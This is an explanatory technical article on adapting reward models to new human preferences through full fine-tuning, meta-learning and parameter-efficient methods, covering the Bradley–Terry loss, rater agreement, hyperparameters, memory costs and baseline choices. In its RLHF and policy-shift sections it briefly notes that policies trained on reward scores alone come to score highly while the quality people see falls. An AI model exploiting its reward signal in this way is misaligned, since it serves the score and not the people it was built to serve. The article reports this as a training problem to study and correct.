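# Full fine-tuning of reward models on new human preferences, compared with meta-learning and parameter-efficient adaptation

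## What is a reward model, and what counts as new preferences?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response to others. AI developers use reward models mainly to train chatbots and other systems built on large language models, which are networks that produce text one word fragment, or token, at a time. To build a reward model, developers collect comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses, then adjust the network until its scores mostly agree with those choices.

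A reward model reflects the comparisons it was trained on, so it can go out of date. A company may want to serve people whose tastes differ from those of the original raters, or extend its chatbot to legal questions or to Korean. The chatbot may also have changed so much in training that it now writes answers unlike any the raters saw. In each case, the company has to adapt the reward model to new comparisons. The simplest method is full fine-tuning, which continues the original training on the new data and lets every parameter (every adjustable number in the network, usually billions of them) change. Other methods change only a small part of the network, or prepare it beforehand so that it adapts quickly. Full fine-tuning is the natural baseline for these methods.

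### From comparisons to a trained policy

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the core problem is that developers cannot define a loss function (the quantity that training drives down) for what people want, so they use preference data as a stand-in. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) adds that human feedback has its biggest advantage where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise. Asking people to pick the better of two answers is a good way to draw out these intuitions. But training a language model takes far more judgments than a team of raters could supply live, so a reward model supplies them in the raters' place.

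Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that most later work follows. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The resulting model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs.
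3. The model from step 1 then answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the answering model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

Only the policy changes in step 3. A policy trained on the score alone tends to produce answers that score very well but that people dislike, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities for its own words move further from those of the step 1 model. In effect, this keeps the policy writing the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

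### The network and its loss

A reward model is mostly an ordinary language model. In the default design that Lambert describes, a developer takes a language model, called the backbone, and attaches a small linear layer, called the reward head, that outputs one number. The backbone takes the prompt and response together and computes a long vector of numbers for each token. The head multiplies each entry in the last token's vector by a weight and adds up the results. In a typical model with eight billion parameters, the head has only about four thousand, so almost everything the model can detect about a response, such as whether it is rude or whether its arithmetic is right, depends on the backbone.

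The link between scores and human choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any margin into a probability between 0 and 1, with a margin of zero giving one half. The loss for a preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

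loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose someone asks for a short note of apology to a neighbour, and the reward model gives draft A a score of 1.3 and draft B a score of 0.9. The margin is 0.4, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 0.60. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. If the rater chose B, it is about 0.91. A model that scored both drafts equally would have a loss of 0.69 whichever draft the rater chose, and a margin of 3 in favour of the chosen draft would reduce the loss to 0.05. Training uses the gradient of the loss to change the parameters so that the average loss over all pairs falls. It usually makes a single pass through the data, because further passes tend to make the model memorise the pairs.

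The formula uses only the margin between the two scores, so scores of 101.3 and 100.9 would give the same result, and a score of 1.3 means nothing by itself. Scores for different prompts also have no common zero, because raters never compare answers to different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by a constant before step 3 so that the contractors' own answers had an average score of zero.

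### Pairwise accuracy, and why it stays low

Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the score difference doesn't affect accuracy, so a correct ranking with a difference of 0.01 counts as much as one with a difference of 4.

Disagreement between people limits how accurate a reward model can be. A reward model gives one verdict per pair, so if people split 70 to 30, the best it can do is side with the 70 and be wrong about the rest. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on raters whose other comparisons were in the training data, but two of those raters, given the same pair, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. At that rate of agreement, a model that always sided with the majority would score between 72.6%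 (if some pairs are unanimous and the others split evenly) and about 84% (if every pair is contested to the same degree). So 72.4% could be close to the best possible score or more than ten points below it, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Other projects have found similar or lower agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers about 63% of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled a set of human-verified pairs without help from language models reproduced the original labels between 76% and 81% of the time. Agreement is low partly because an overall judgement combines several questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on which response was better overall, 69.00% on which was more helpful, and 66.53% on which was safer. Two people can agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer,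 but still disagree on which is better overall because they weigh helpfulness and safety differently.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but close calls cannot explain all of the inconsistency, because the researchers had picked pairs whose responses differed substantially, and participants had first rated one response "much better" in 46 of the 75 comparisons. A reward model built for a single person would probably also fall well short of 100% agreement with that person's choices.

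Some of the disagreement may be error. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons in different random orders. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher. Reversing the labels on the worst fifth of the data improved accuracy on held-out pairs, which fits the idea that many of the labels were mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points to work that treats some disagreement as a real difference in values. Reversing a label corrects an accidental click but misrepresents an annotator who holds a minority preference. Held-out accuracy would probably rise in both cases, because most held-out labels come from the majority.

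### New people, new subjects, new outputs

Papers use "new preferences" to describe at least three situations, which differ in what has changed and how many labels a developer can expect to get.

New preferences may come from new people, though sometimes this makes little difference. When Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. But all the groups had been recruited in the same way, so this is weak evidence about people from another country or profession, and even weaker evidence about one person with unusual tastes. A pooled reward model, one trained on everybody's comparisons together, cannot distinguish a pair of responses that divides people into two firmly opposed camps from a pair that nobody cares about. In both cases the margin between the two scores is near zero, and knowing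 who is asking would help only with the divisive pair. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) claims that a pooled model also cannot distinguish pairs on which all raters agree from pairs on which they split evenly. That seems too strong, because the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the margin towards zero on an even split and far from zero on a unanimous pair. In Anthropic's tests, the margins of models trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted the actual rate of human choices very well.

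Finding out what one person likes takes a lot of that person's time. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, define an unseen user as someone who is absent from training and supplies a few comparisons afterwards. The number of comparisons per person can be very small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants each did a paid session of roughly half an hour, part of which they spent assembling a personal profile. The researchers collected 821 usable judgments, about nine per person, but only 291 were clear enough to train and test on, a little over three per person.

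A new domain or language brings far more data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons built at the chip maker NVIDIA, including 4,918 on science and engineering, 8,857 on code and 8,063 in languages other than English. Science raters had to have relevant degrees and code raters had to have software jobs, and three to five people judged every pair. The multilingual part is spread unevenly over 13 languages, with 30% in Chinese and only 2%, or about 170 comparisons, in Indonesian. The team also dropped pairs on which raters disagreed widely, and kept only the three closest judgments on the rest. This makes the training data cleaner, but accuracy on such a set will look higher than accuracy on raw human choices.

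Finally, the responses may be new because the policy has changed. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this is a problem even when human preferences stay the same. A reward model approximates human judgment, and training finds the approximation that works best on the responses in the data, which come from the policy before reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, a different approximation would work best on its new responses, and adding more comparisons of the old responses does not fix the mismatch. The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people see levels off or falls. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes mathematically between this policy shift and prompt shift, which is a change in what users ask.

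The direct remedy is to have people compare the new answers. Anthropic did this in 2022. After collecting 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons with its initial model, it gathered another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons over about five weeks, using policies that it updated roughly weekly. Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce than the original policy was. This makes the estimate noisier, because a small number of old pairs can receive most of the weight.

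How to adapt a reward model depends a good deal on whether the old labels are still valid. They are when the subject or the policy is new. An English speaker's preference between two English answers is still valid after Korean data are added, so a developer can train on the old and new comparisons together. But a new person may prefer the other response in a pair from the original data. One score per response then can't match both people's choices, and the developer has to discard the old label, at least for that person, or keep a separate adjustment for each person.

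### Ways to adapt

The main options differ in how much of the network the new comparisons can change. From least to most:

- Put examples in the input: the reward model receives a description of the person, or some of their earlier choices, along with the prompt, and its parameters stay as they are.
- Reweight fixed components: the developer trains several scoring functions in advance, and for each new person fits only the weights that combine them into a final score.
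- Update a small part: most of the network stays frozen while training changes a small set of parameters, such as the reward head or the thin extra matrices of low-rank adaptation (LoRA).
- Start from a meta-learned point: earlier training on many small adaptation problems, as in model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), produces starting values from which a few steps on new comparisons go a long way, whether those steps change the whole network or a part of it.
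- Update everything: full fine-tuning continues training on the new comparisons with the backbone and the head both free to change.

Developers can combine these methods. For example, Cai and colleagues fit each new person's weights over shared scoring functions and use meta-learning to choose the initial weights.

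## What happens when every parameter of a reward model is updated?

Full fine-tuning repeats the original training of a reward model with new comparisons as the data. The developer loads a network that already works as a language model or as a reward model, and a training program then loops through five steps:

1. It draws a batch of preference pairs, for example 256.
2. It runs both responses of every pair, each with its prompt, through the network. A batch of 256 pairs gives 512 scores.
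3. It computes the Bradley–Terry loss of each pair from the margin between the two scores, and averages the losses over the batch.
4. It works backwards from the loss through the head and every layer of the backbone, to find how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The resulting list of numbers, one per parameter, is the gradient, and this step is the backward pass.
5. An optimiser, nearly always a version of an algorithm called Adam, uses the gradient to change every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

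An epoch is one pass through all the pairs. With 5,000 new pairs in batches of 256, an epoch takes about 20 steps. Training ends after a fixed number of epochs, or when results on held-out pairs stop improving.

### How far each pair moves the model

Write m for the margin, r(preferred) − r(rejected). The loss for one pair is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). The margin depends on the parameters only through the two scores, so by the chain rule

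gradient of the loss = −(1 − σ(m)) × [∇r(preferred) − ∇r(rejected)],

where ∇r of a response lists how fast its score rises as each parameter rises. Training moves the parameters against the gradient. Each pair therefore pushes them along the difference of the two score gradients, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the other. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(m), or one minus the probability that the model already gave to the person's choice.

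In the earlier example of the apology note, the reward model preferred draft A by a margin of 0.4. If the rater agrees, the pair has a weight of 0.40. The weight falls quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin in favour of the person's choice | Predicted probability of that choice | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
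| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it. Suppose an existing reward model ranks 240 pairs in a batch of 256 correctly with a margin of 3 and gets the other 16 wrong by the same margin. The 16 pairs have a combined weight of about 15 in the update, against about 11 for the 240. More than half of the total weight therefore comes from the 6 per cent of pairs on which the new preferences differ from the old model's rankings.

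Mistaken labels also get large weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues give examples from the Anthropic comparisons on which they trained ten reward models. One pair, about how to study for a test, had an average margin of −5.86, which gives it a weight of 0.997, and they class its label as incorrect. Another, in which the preferred response refuses to give out a singer's home address, had an average margin of 9.16, which gives it a weight of 0.0001.

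If two people give opposite labels to the same pair, their pushes point in opposite directions and cancel out once the margin is zero.

Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, so giving every pair a weight of 0.05 would not shrink the steps in proportion. A pair's weight matters mainly relative to the weights of the other pairs in recent batches.

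### What changes in the backbone and the head

A score is w·h + b, where h is the backbone's vector for the last token, w the head's weights and b a constant. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) splits the gradient into a part for the head and a part for the backbone. For the head's weights, the difference between the two score gradients is h(preferred) − h(rejected). The constant b cancels out, so training never changes it. For the backbone, the difference depends on w, so training changes the backbone's parameters to move the preferred response's vector, relative to the rejected response's, in the direction that raises the score.

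Training only the head would leave the backbone's vectors unchanged and reduce the task to logistic regression on those vectors. That may be enough if the vectors already capture what the new people care about, such as length or politeness, and the head only has to weigh it differently. But suppose the backbone gives nearly the same vector to two Korean legal answers, one of which cites a repealed law. The head could give them clearly different scores only by using very large weights, which would also exaggerate small differences between other responses. Full fine-tuning can change the backbone so that the two vectors differ more.

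Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, give some evidence that the backbone has to be updated at least once. They started from a seven-billion-parameter language model that had never predicted rewards, and found that training only small added matrices did not work well. They had to update the whole backbone on one preference dataset before the small matrices became useful on another. They observed this while developing their method, and it concerns the first conversion of a language model into a reward model, so it doesn't show that a reward model needs another full update for each new group of people.

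The split also exposes a weakness in the loss, which produces only a small update when a pair's two vectors are close together, even if the model ranks the pair wrongly. For the head, the size of the gradient is exactly the pair's weight times the distance between its vectors. Xie and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, the same distance limits the size of the backbone's gradient. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal weights, the gradient still grew with distance. For example, two programs that differ by one bug have similar vectors, so they produce a smaller update than a refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request, whose vectors are far apart.

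NormBT, a remedy for this bias, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance in recent batches and divides it by the pair's own distance. In four experiments (two small language models, each trained on two datasets of 80,000 pairs), it raised average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Accuracy in the reasoning category rose by 3 to 8 points, while the other categories changed little or, in one case, fell by 2. So the bias probably matters most when new preferences depend on small details. That would make it a bigger concern for a developer adapting a model to code reviewers than for one adapting it to people who like shorter answers.

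### Choosing a starting point

A developer can start from a plain language model, one tuned to follow instructions, or an existing reward model. Either kind of language model needs a new head with random weights, so the first updates push the backbone's vectors in an arbitrary direction. An existing reward model already has a trained head. According to the online edition of Lambert's RLHF Book, the usual choice for a first reward model is the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage of training.

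Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this choice in *RewardBench 2*, for which they trained 120 reward models. In their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. With the same training data, the best reward model built on the plain version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and the best one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores were 68.2 and 73.3. Most answers in this benchmark can be checked as right or wrong, so the gap may be smaller for matters of taste. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also found large differences from changing only the language model. It reports that models which had already undergone RLHF or similar training did worse on RewardBench's reasoning category, so a model from a later stage of training is not always a better starting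 point.

A developer who adapts a reward model for a particular policy has good reason to choose one from the policy's family of models, even if a reward model from another family has a higher benchmark score. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Nine reasonably good reward models built on Tulu models, and trained on prompts like those used for the policy, raised that average to about 60, although their benchmark scores ranged from 50 to 69. Three built on Llama's instruction-tuned model had higher benchmark scores, between 69 and 73, but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

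The case for starting from an existing reward model depends on how many new comparisons there are. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, first trained models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as preferred. They then fine-tuned these models on three smaller preference datasets, and compared the results with fine-tuning that skipped the forum stage. Averaged over their 18 accuracy tests, the forum stage added the following:

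| New pairs | Gain with 7 billion parameters | Gain with 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| about 7,000 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| about 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| about 800,000 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

Training on forum votes first helped most with the smallest dataset, though the three datasets also differ in content. With 7,000 pairs, it raised the smaller model's accuracy at spotting polished but wrong answers from 78.9% to 86.6%, but raised its accuracy on votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena only from 63.3% to 64.9%. The model seems to have learned more about errors than about taste from the forum votes, so these results are weaker support for reusing a reward model when the new data come from people with different tastes.

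### Learning rate, batch size and when to stop

The learning rate sets the size of each step, and recent recipes use similar values. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for models with eight billion parameters and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for smaller ones during development, then 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all the final models. Wang, Lin and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the forum stage at every size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. *RLBFF* (2025), which trained on the HelpSteer3-Preference comparisons, tried 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for each model and kept the best.

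Each Adam step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, so 20 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ change it by no more than about 0.00006. If a typical parameter has a size of 0.02, that is a change of at most about 0.3%. The effect on the scores can still be large because billions of parameters move in a coordinated way.

Batch sizes vary much more. The Skywork team used 256 pairs per batch in development and 10,240 in the final runs. The larger batch cut computation by about 35% without changing final performance, but a developer with 5,000 new pairs could not fill one. For their 7,000-pair dataset, Wang, Lin and colleagues reduced the batch to 128, which gives about 55 steps per epoch.

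Researchers disagree about the number of epochs. *RLBFF* stopped after one because Bradley–Terry models "are known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". Malik and colleagues tested this rule, and their results depend on the learning rate. These are the scores on their benchmark for reward models that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained on 270,000 pairs:

| Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
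|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch helped by about three points and a third added nothing. At the highest rate, every extra epoch made the results worse. The second epoch added only 1.1 points with other data and 0.3 points with another language model, and these gains could be noise. One epoch is a safe default, but two are worth trying at a low learning rate. GPT-4o labeled these 270,000 pairs, and human labels are probably noisier, which would make extra epochs riskier.

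The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. A pair's weight never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margins of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained only on the tenth of the Anthropic data with the strongest preferences, the training loss soon fell almost to zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. A better rule is to save the model at intervals and keep the version that does best on held-out pairs. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained for at least two epochs and kept the version with the lowest held-out loss. In its development cycle, the Skywork team kept the version with the highest accuracy on pairs that people had verified. These two measures can lead to different choices, because a model that becomes more confident about pairs it ranks wrongly has a higher loss but the same accuracy. Both require setting aside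 some of the new comparisons for testing, which is a significant drawback when there are only a few hundred.

Label smoothing also limits the margins, by training the model towards a probability of, say, 0.9 for the person's choice instead of 1. The weight of a pair becomes 0.9 − σ(m), which is zero at a margin of 2.2 and negative beyond it, so training narrows wider margins. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that label smoothing helped considerably on the strongest preferences. Xie and colleagues, who used a broad mixture of data, found that it lowered the average RewardBench score from 72.3 to 70.0 with one language model and from 75.2 to 74.4 with another. It seems more suitable for particular datasets than as a default.

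### New data alone, or old and new together

A developer who already has a reward model can continue training it on the new pairs alone or on a mixture of new and old pairs. They can also start again from the language model and train on all the pairs. Training on the new pairs alone takes the least compute, but the model may forget some of what it learned before.

The gradient formula explains why old pairs make a good safeguard. At the start, the model ranks most of them correctly, so they have small weights in the gradient and interfere little with learning from the new pairs. If training on the new pairs starts to undo an old ranking, that pair's margin shrinks, its weight rises, and its gradient counters the change.

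Training a reward model on two datasets together can preserve the strengths of each. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tulu preference data, on an earlier Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs, and on both. When they started from Llama's instruction-tuned model, training on Tulu gave scores of 75.4 for factual accuracy and 76.2 for staying on topic, while training on Skywork gave 62.5 and 92.3. Training on both gave 74.3 and 90.7, close to the better score in each case. The combination also gave the highest average score for every language model they tried.

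More data is not always better, however. The Skywork team trained one reward model on each of several dozen public preference datasets and another on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single dataset. The team also noticed in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. They describe this finding as under-studied, but it is consistent with the mathematics. When opposite labels cancel on the content of a response, the remaining gradient comes from other differences between the preferred and rejected responses. This is one more reason to discard old labels that the new people disagree with.

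The Skywork team did something close to retraining from the language model when it measured the progress of its data collection. For each round, it trained a reward model on all the curated pairs gathered so far. This avoids depending on the order in which the data arrived, but it takes more compute every round. The final Skywork dataset has 26 million pairs, so adding 5,000 new ones and retraining would mean processing about 5,000 times as many pairs as training on the new ones alone. The *WorldPM* results do not show whether the extra compute is worthwhile, because the models that skipped the forum stage never saw the forum data. A fair test would give both models the same pairs and vary only the order.

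### Memory and storage

Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the same model, because the optimiser keeps several numbers for every parameter. In the common set-up, called mixed precision, the network computes with 16-bit numbers and the optimiser works with 32-bit ones. A byte is 8 bits, so for a model with eight billion parameters the arithmetic is:

| What the memory holds | Bytes per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters |
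|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Precise copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The precise copy is necessary because the steps are small. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding would erase a change of 0.000003. Some set-ups also store the gradient in 32 bits, which brings the total to 144 GB.

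The total leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. These grow with the number and length of the responses a chip processes at once. The Skywork team allowed up to 16,384 tokens for each prompt and response together, and its final batches had 160 pairs per chip. A chip can process such a batch a few pairs at a time, adding up the gradients before the optimiser updates the parameters.

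The Skywork team used Nvidia H800 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each, too little to hold the 128 GB. The team spread the work over 64 of them with a method called ZeRO. The version they used keeps the 16-bit parameters and gradient (32 GB) on every chip and divides the other 96 GB among the 64, so each holds about 33.5 GB plus activations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives reward model sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, the smallest needs under 6 GB and the largest 1,120 GB, which would fill 14 H800s before any activations. The Skywork team stopped at eight billion parameters because larger models cost more to train and run, although it expected them to perform better.

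Once training ends, the developer can discard everything except the 16-bit parameters, which take up about 16 GB for an eight-billion-parameter model. That is a modest amount for a company that adapts one reward model to a new subject, but full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each separately adapted version is another complete copy. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, where M is the size of the backbone and L is the size of a head, k separate reward models take k(M + L) parameters, while k heads on one shared backbone take M + kL. Full copies for each of a thousand people would fill 16 terabytes, while a thousand heads would add about 8 megabytes to a single 16 GB backbone.

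Running the copies is harder than storing them, because a reward model has to be in a chip's memory to score anything. Zhang and colleagues wanted to average the scores of three separately trained reward models during reinforcement learning, but could not because the training run would have had to load all three.

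## Why is full fine-tuning the standard baseline, and do published comparisons really use it?

Most researchers mean full fine-tuning when they call a way of training reward models "standard", even though it takes a lot of memory and storage. It became the standard largely for historical reasons, and papers often use the labels "fine-tuning" or "standard" for experiments that do something other than full fine-tuning.

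### How updating everything became the default

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. Their reward models were small networks trained from scratch, so there was no pretrained backbone to freeze, and supervised learning adjusted all the parameters to fit every comparison collected so far. With only several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, overfitting was already a concern, so the researchers held out over a third of the data for each network and tuned a penalty on large parameters to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

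*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) introduced the practice of building a reward model from a pretrained language model with a random linear head, on the grounds that a reward model has to understand language. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did the same for summaries of Reddit posts, using models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters that had already learned to summarise. Ouyang and colleagues then built InstructGPT on this work. After LoRA appeared in 2021, full fine-tuning needed a name to distinguish it from the new method. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) defines standard RLHF as the version where "all the parameters of the reward model and policy are fine-tuned".

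Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model on all the labels they had collected up to then, and their final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. Like the other early projects, they did not adapt a finished reward model to a few new labels. Their work is therefore a good precedent for updating every parameter on a large combined dataset, but a much weaker one for continuing to train a reward model on ten comparisons from one new person.

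### Do the reasons for using it hold up?

Full fine-tuning can represent any solution that a more restricted method can, which is one argument for using it as the baseline. It can change the reward head along with the rest of the network, and it can directly make the change to a weight matrix that LoRA makes by adding a product of two thin matrices. But training may not find the best of these solutions. With several billion parameters, many settings will fit a hundred comparisons, and some of them rank new pairs badly.

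The argument also fails for methods that give the model information about the user. A pooled reward model gives a response the same score for every user, however many of its parameters are trainable. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a dataset with two simulated users, one who prefers the more helpful response and one who prefers the more honest one. The model scored 49.9%, as expected if the two users disagree on nearly every test pair. Fully fine-tuning a separate copy for each user could avoid this problem.

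Full fine-tuning also needs no collection of related tasks, whereas meta-learning does. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) treats each language as a task. It meta-trains reward models on 16,000 comparisons from each of four languages, then adapts them to a fifth, in some cases with only 100 comparisons. A developer with only those 100 comparisons could still fine-tune. This advantage matters less often than it seems to, because a developer with a reward model to adapt usually also has the comparisons it was trained on. When those are available, a baseline that ignores them is too easy to beat. With such a baseline, the multilingual experiment would mostly measure the benefit of the 64,000 extra comparisons.

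Full fine-tuning is also attractive because it has few design choices. A developer has to set the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs. LoRA adds a rank and a choice of which matrices to adapt. With the method of Cai and colleagues, the developer has to choose the number of shared scoring functions, separate learning rates for the inner loop (which adapts to one user) and the outer loop (which updates the starting point that all users share), a rule for splitting each user's data between the loops, and two settings that control how much extra weight hard-to-predict users get.

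Full fine-tuning has few settings to choose, but they matter a lot. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates. They also trained with three to ten random seeds, because the data order and the head's random starting values both affected the results. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues described earlier, too high a learning rate lowered scores by about 4 to 12 points. Many adaptation papers report smaller gains than that, so a badly chosen learning rate for the baseline could account for the whole result.

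Finally, full fine-tuning is supposed to be hard to beat when labels are plentiful. The evidence supports this but doesn't show that full fine-tuning is better than the alternatives. Sidahmed and colleagues compared it with LoRA on three text preference datasets of 42,000 to about 350,000 comparisons each. The two methods scored within about two points of each other on all three datasets, and LoRA scored higher on two.

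### Four different baselines

Papers use "fine-tuning", "standard" or simply "Bradley–Terry" for at least four procedures:

- **All parameters, target data only.** Each new person, language or subject gets its own fully updated copy of the model. This is full fine-tuning on new preferences in the strict sense.
- **All parameters, pooled data.** This is a pooled reward model whose backbone and head both train.
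- **A small network on frozen embeddings.** Training fits only a small network that turns the backbone's vectors, called embeddings, into scores.
- **LoRA, target data only.** Only the added matrices learn from the new comparisons.

The conclusion depends on which of these baselines a personalised method beats. If it beats a pooled model, then information about the user helps, but ordinary fine-tuning on that user's comparisons might have helped just as much. If it beats a small network on frozen embeddings, a model whose backbone was also fine-tuned might still have done better than both.

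The table shows what the main baselines in four recent studies train. "Apparently" marks cases in which the paper does not state it outright.

| Study | Name of the baseline | What it trains | Data | Accuracy of full fine-tuning on target data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidahmed and colleagues | Full-tuning | Every parameter | Target dataset | Reported |
| Cai and colleagues | BT | Apparently a small network on frozen embeddings | Pooled users | Not reported |
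| Lin and colleagues | Standard RLHF | LoRA matrices | Target language | Not reported |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | BTL | Apparently every parameter | Pooled users | Not reported (timed only) |

### What the methods sections show

Cai and colleagues write that "most methods" in their comparison use the same embeddings from a pretrained reward model, but they do not list which methods. The Bradley–Terry baseline is probably one of them, judging by the hardware. They ran the experiments on an Nvidia RTX A5000, which has 24 GB of memory, and the reward model that supplied the embeddings has eight billion parameters. Updating all of those parameters would take at least six such cards, by the arithmetic in the previous section. So their reported gain of roughly one to two points over this baseline is most likely a gain over a small pooled network.

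They also state that training a separate model for each user causes overfitting. This is plausible when a user supplies only a few comparisons, but their results do not test it, because no baseline fully fine-tunes a model for each user. When they kept the embeddings frozen but trained each user's weights independently, without meta-learning, accuracy fell. This is decent evidence that meta-learning helps when only a few weights can change. They leave meta-learning of the full model to future work.

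The "standard" baseline in the multilingual study is LoRA on the target language. Lin and colleagues adapted only BLOOM reward models, with 1.7 and 7.1 billion parameters, and used LoRA for both. This is easy to miss because the paper mentions LoRA in a sentence about saving memory.

Yet they did use full fine-tuning for the judges, which were separate reward models that compared each trained policy's answers with those of the untrained policy. They trained each judge on the entire preference dataset, which has about 42,000 comparisons per language, and reported how often the trained policy won. This fits the common view that full fine-tuning is the safe choice when labels are plentiful. The judges don't show how full fine-tuning would have done with the 100 comparisons that the competing methods had. A judge with the same architecture and data source as the models it helps to evaluate may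 share some of their errors, so these win rates are only indirect evidence about what people prefer.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing full fine-tuning for individual users. According to their appendix, they fine-tuned the reward model for three steps on four of a user's comparisons, scored the target responses and then reset the parameters. The notation implies that all parameters were trainable, but the text does not confirm it. They report that their own method was 6.2 to 9.7 times faster, but none of their tables gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned models.

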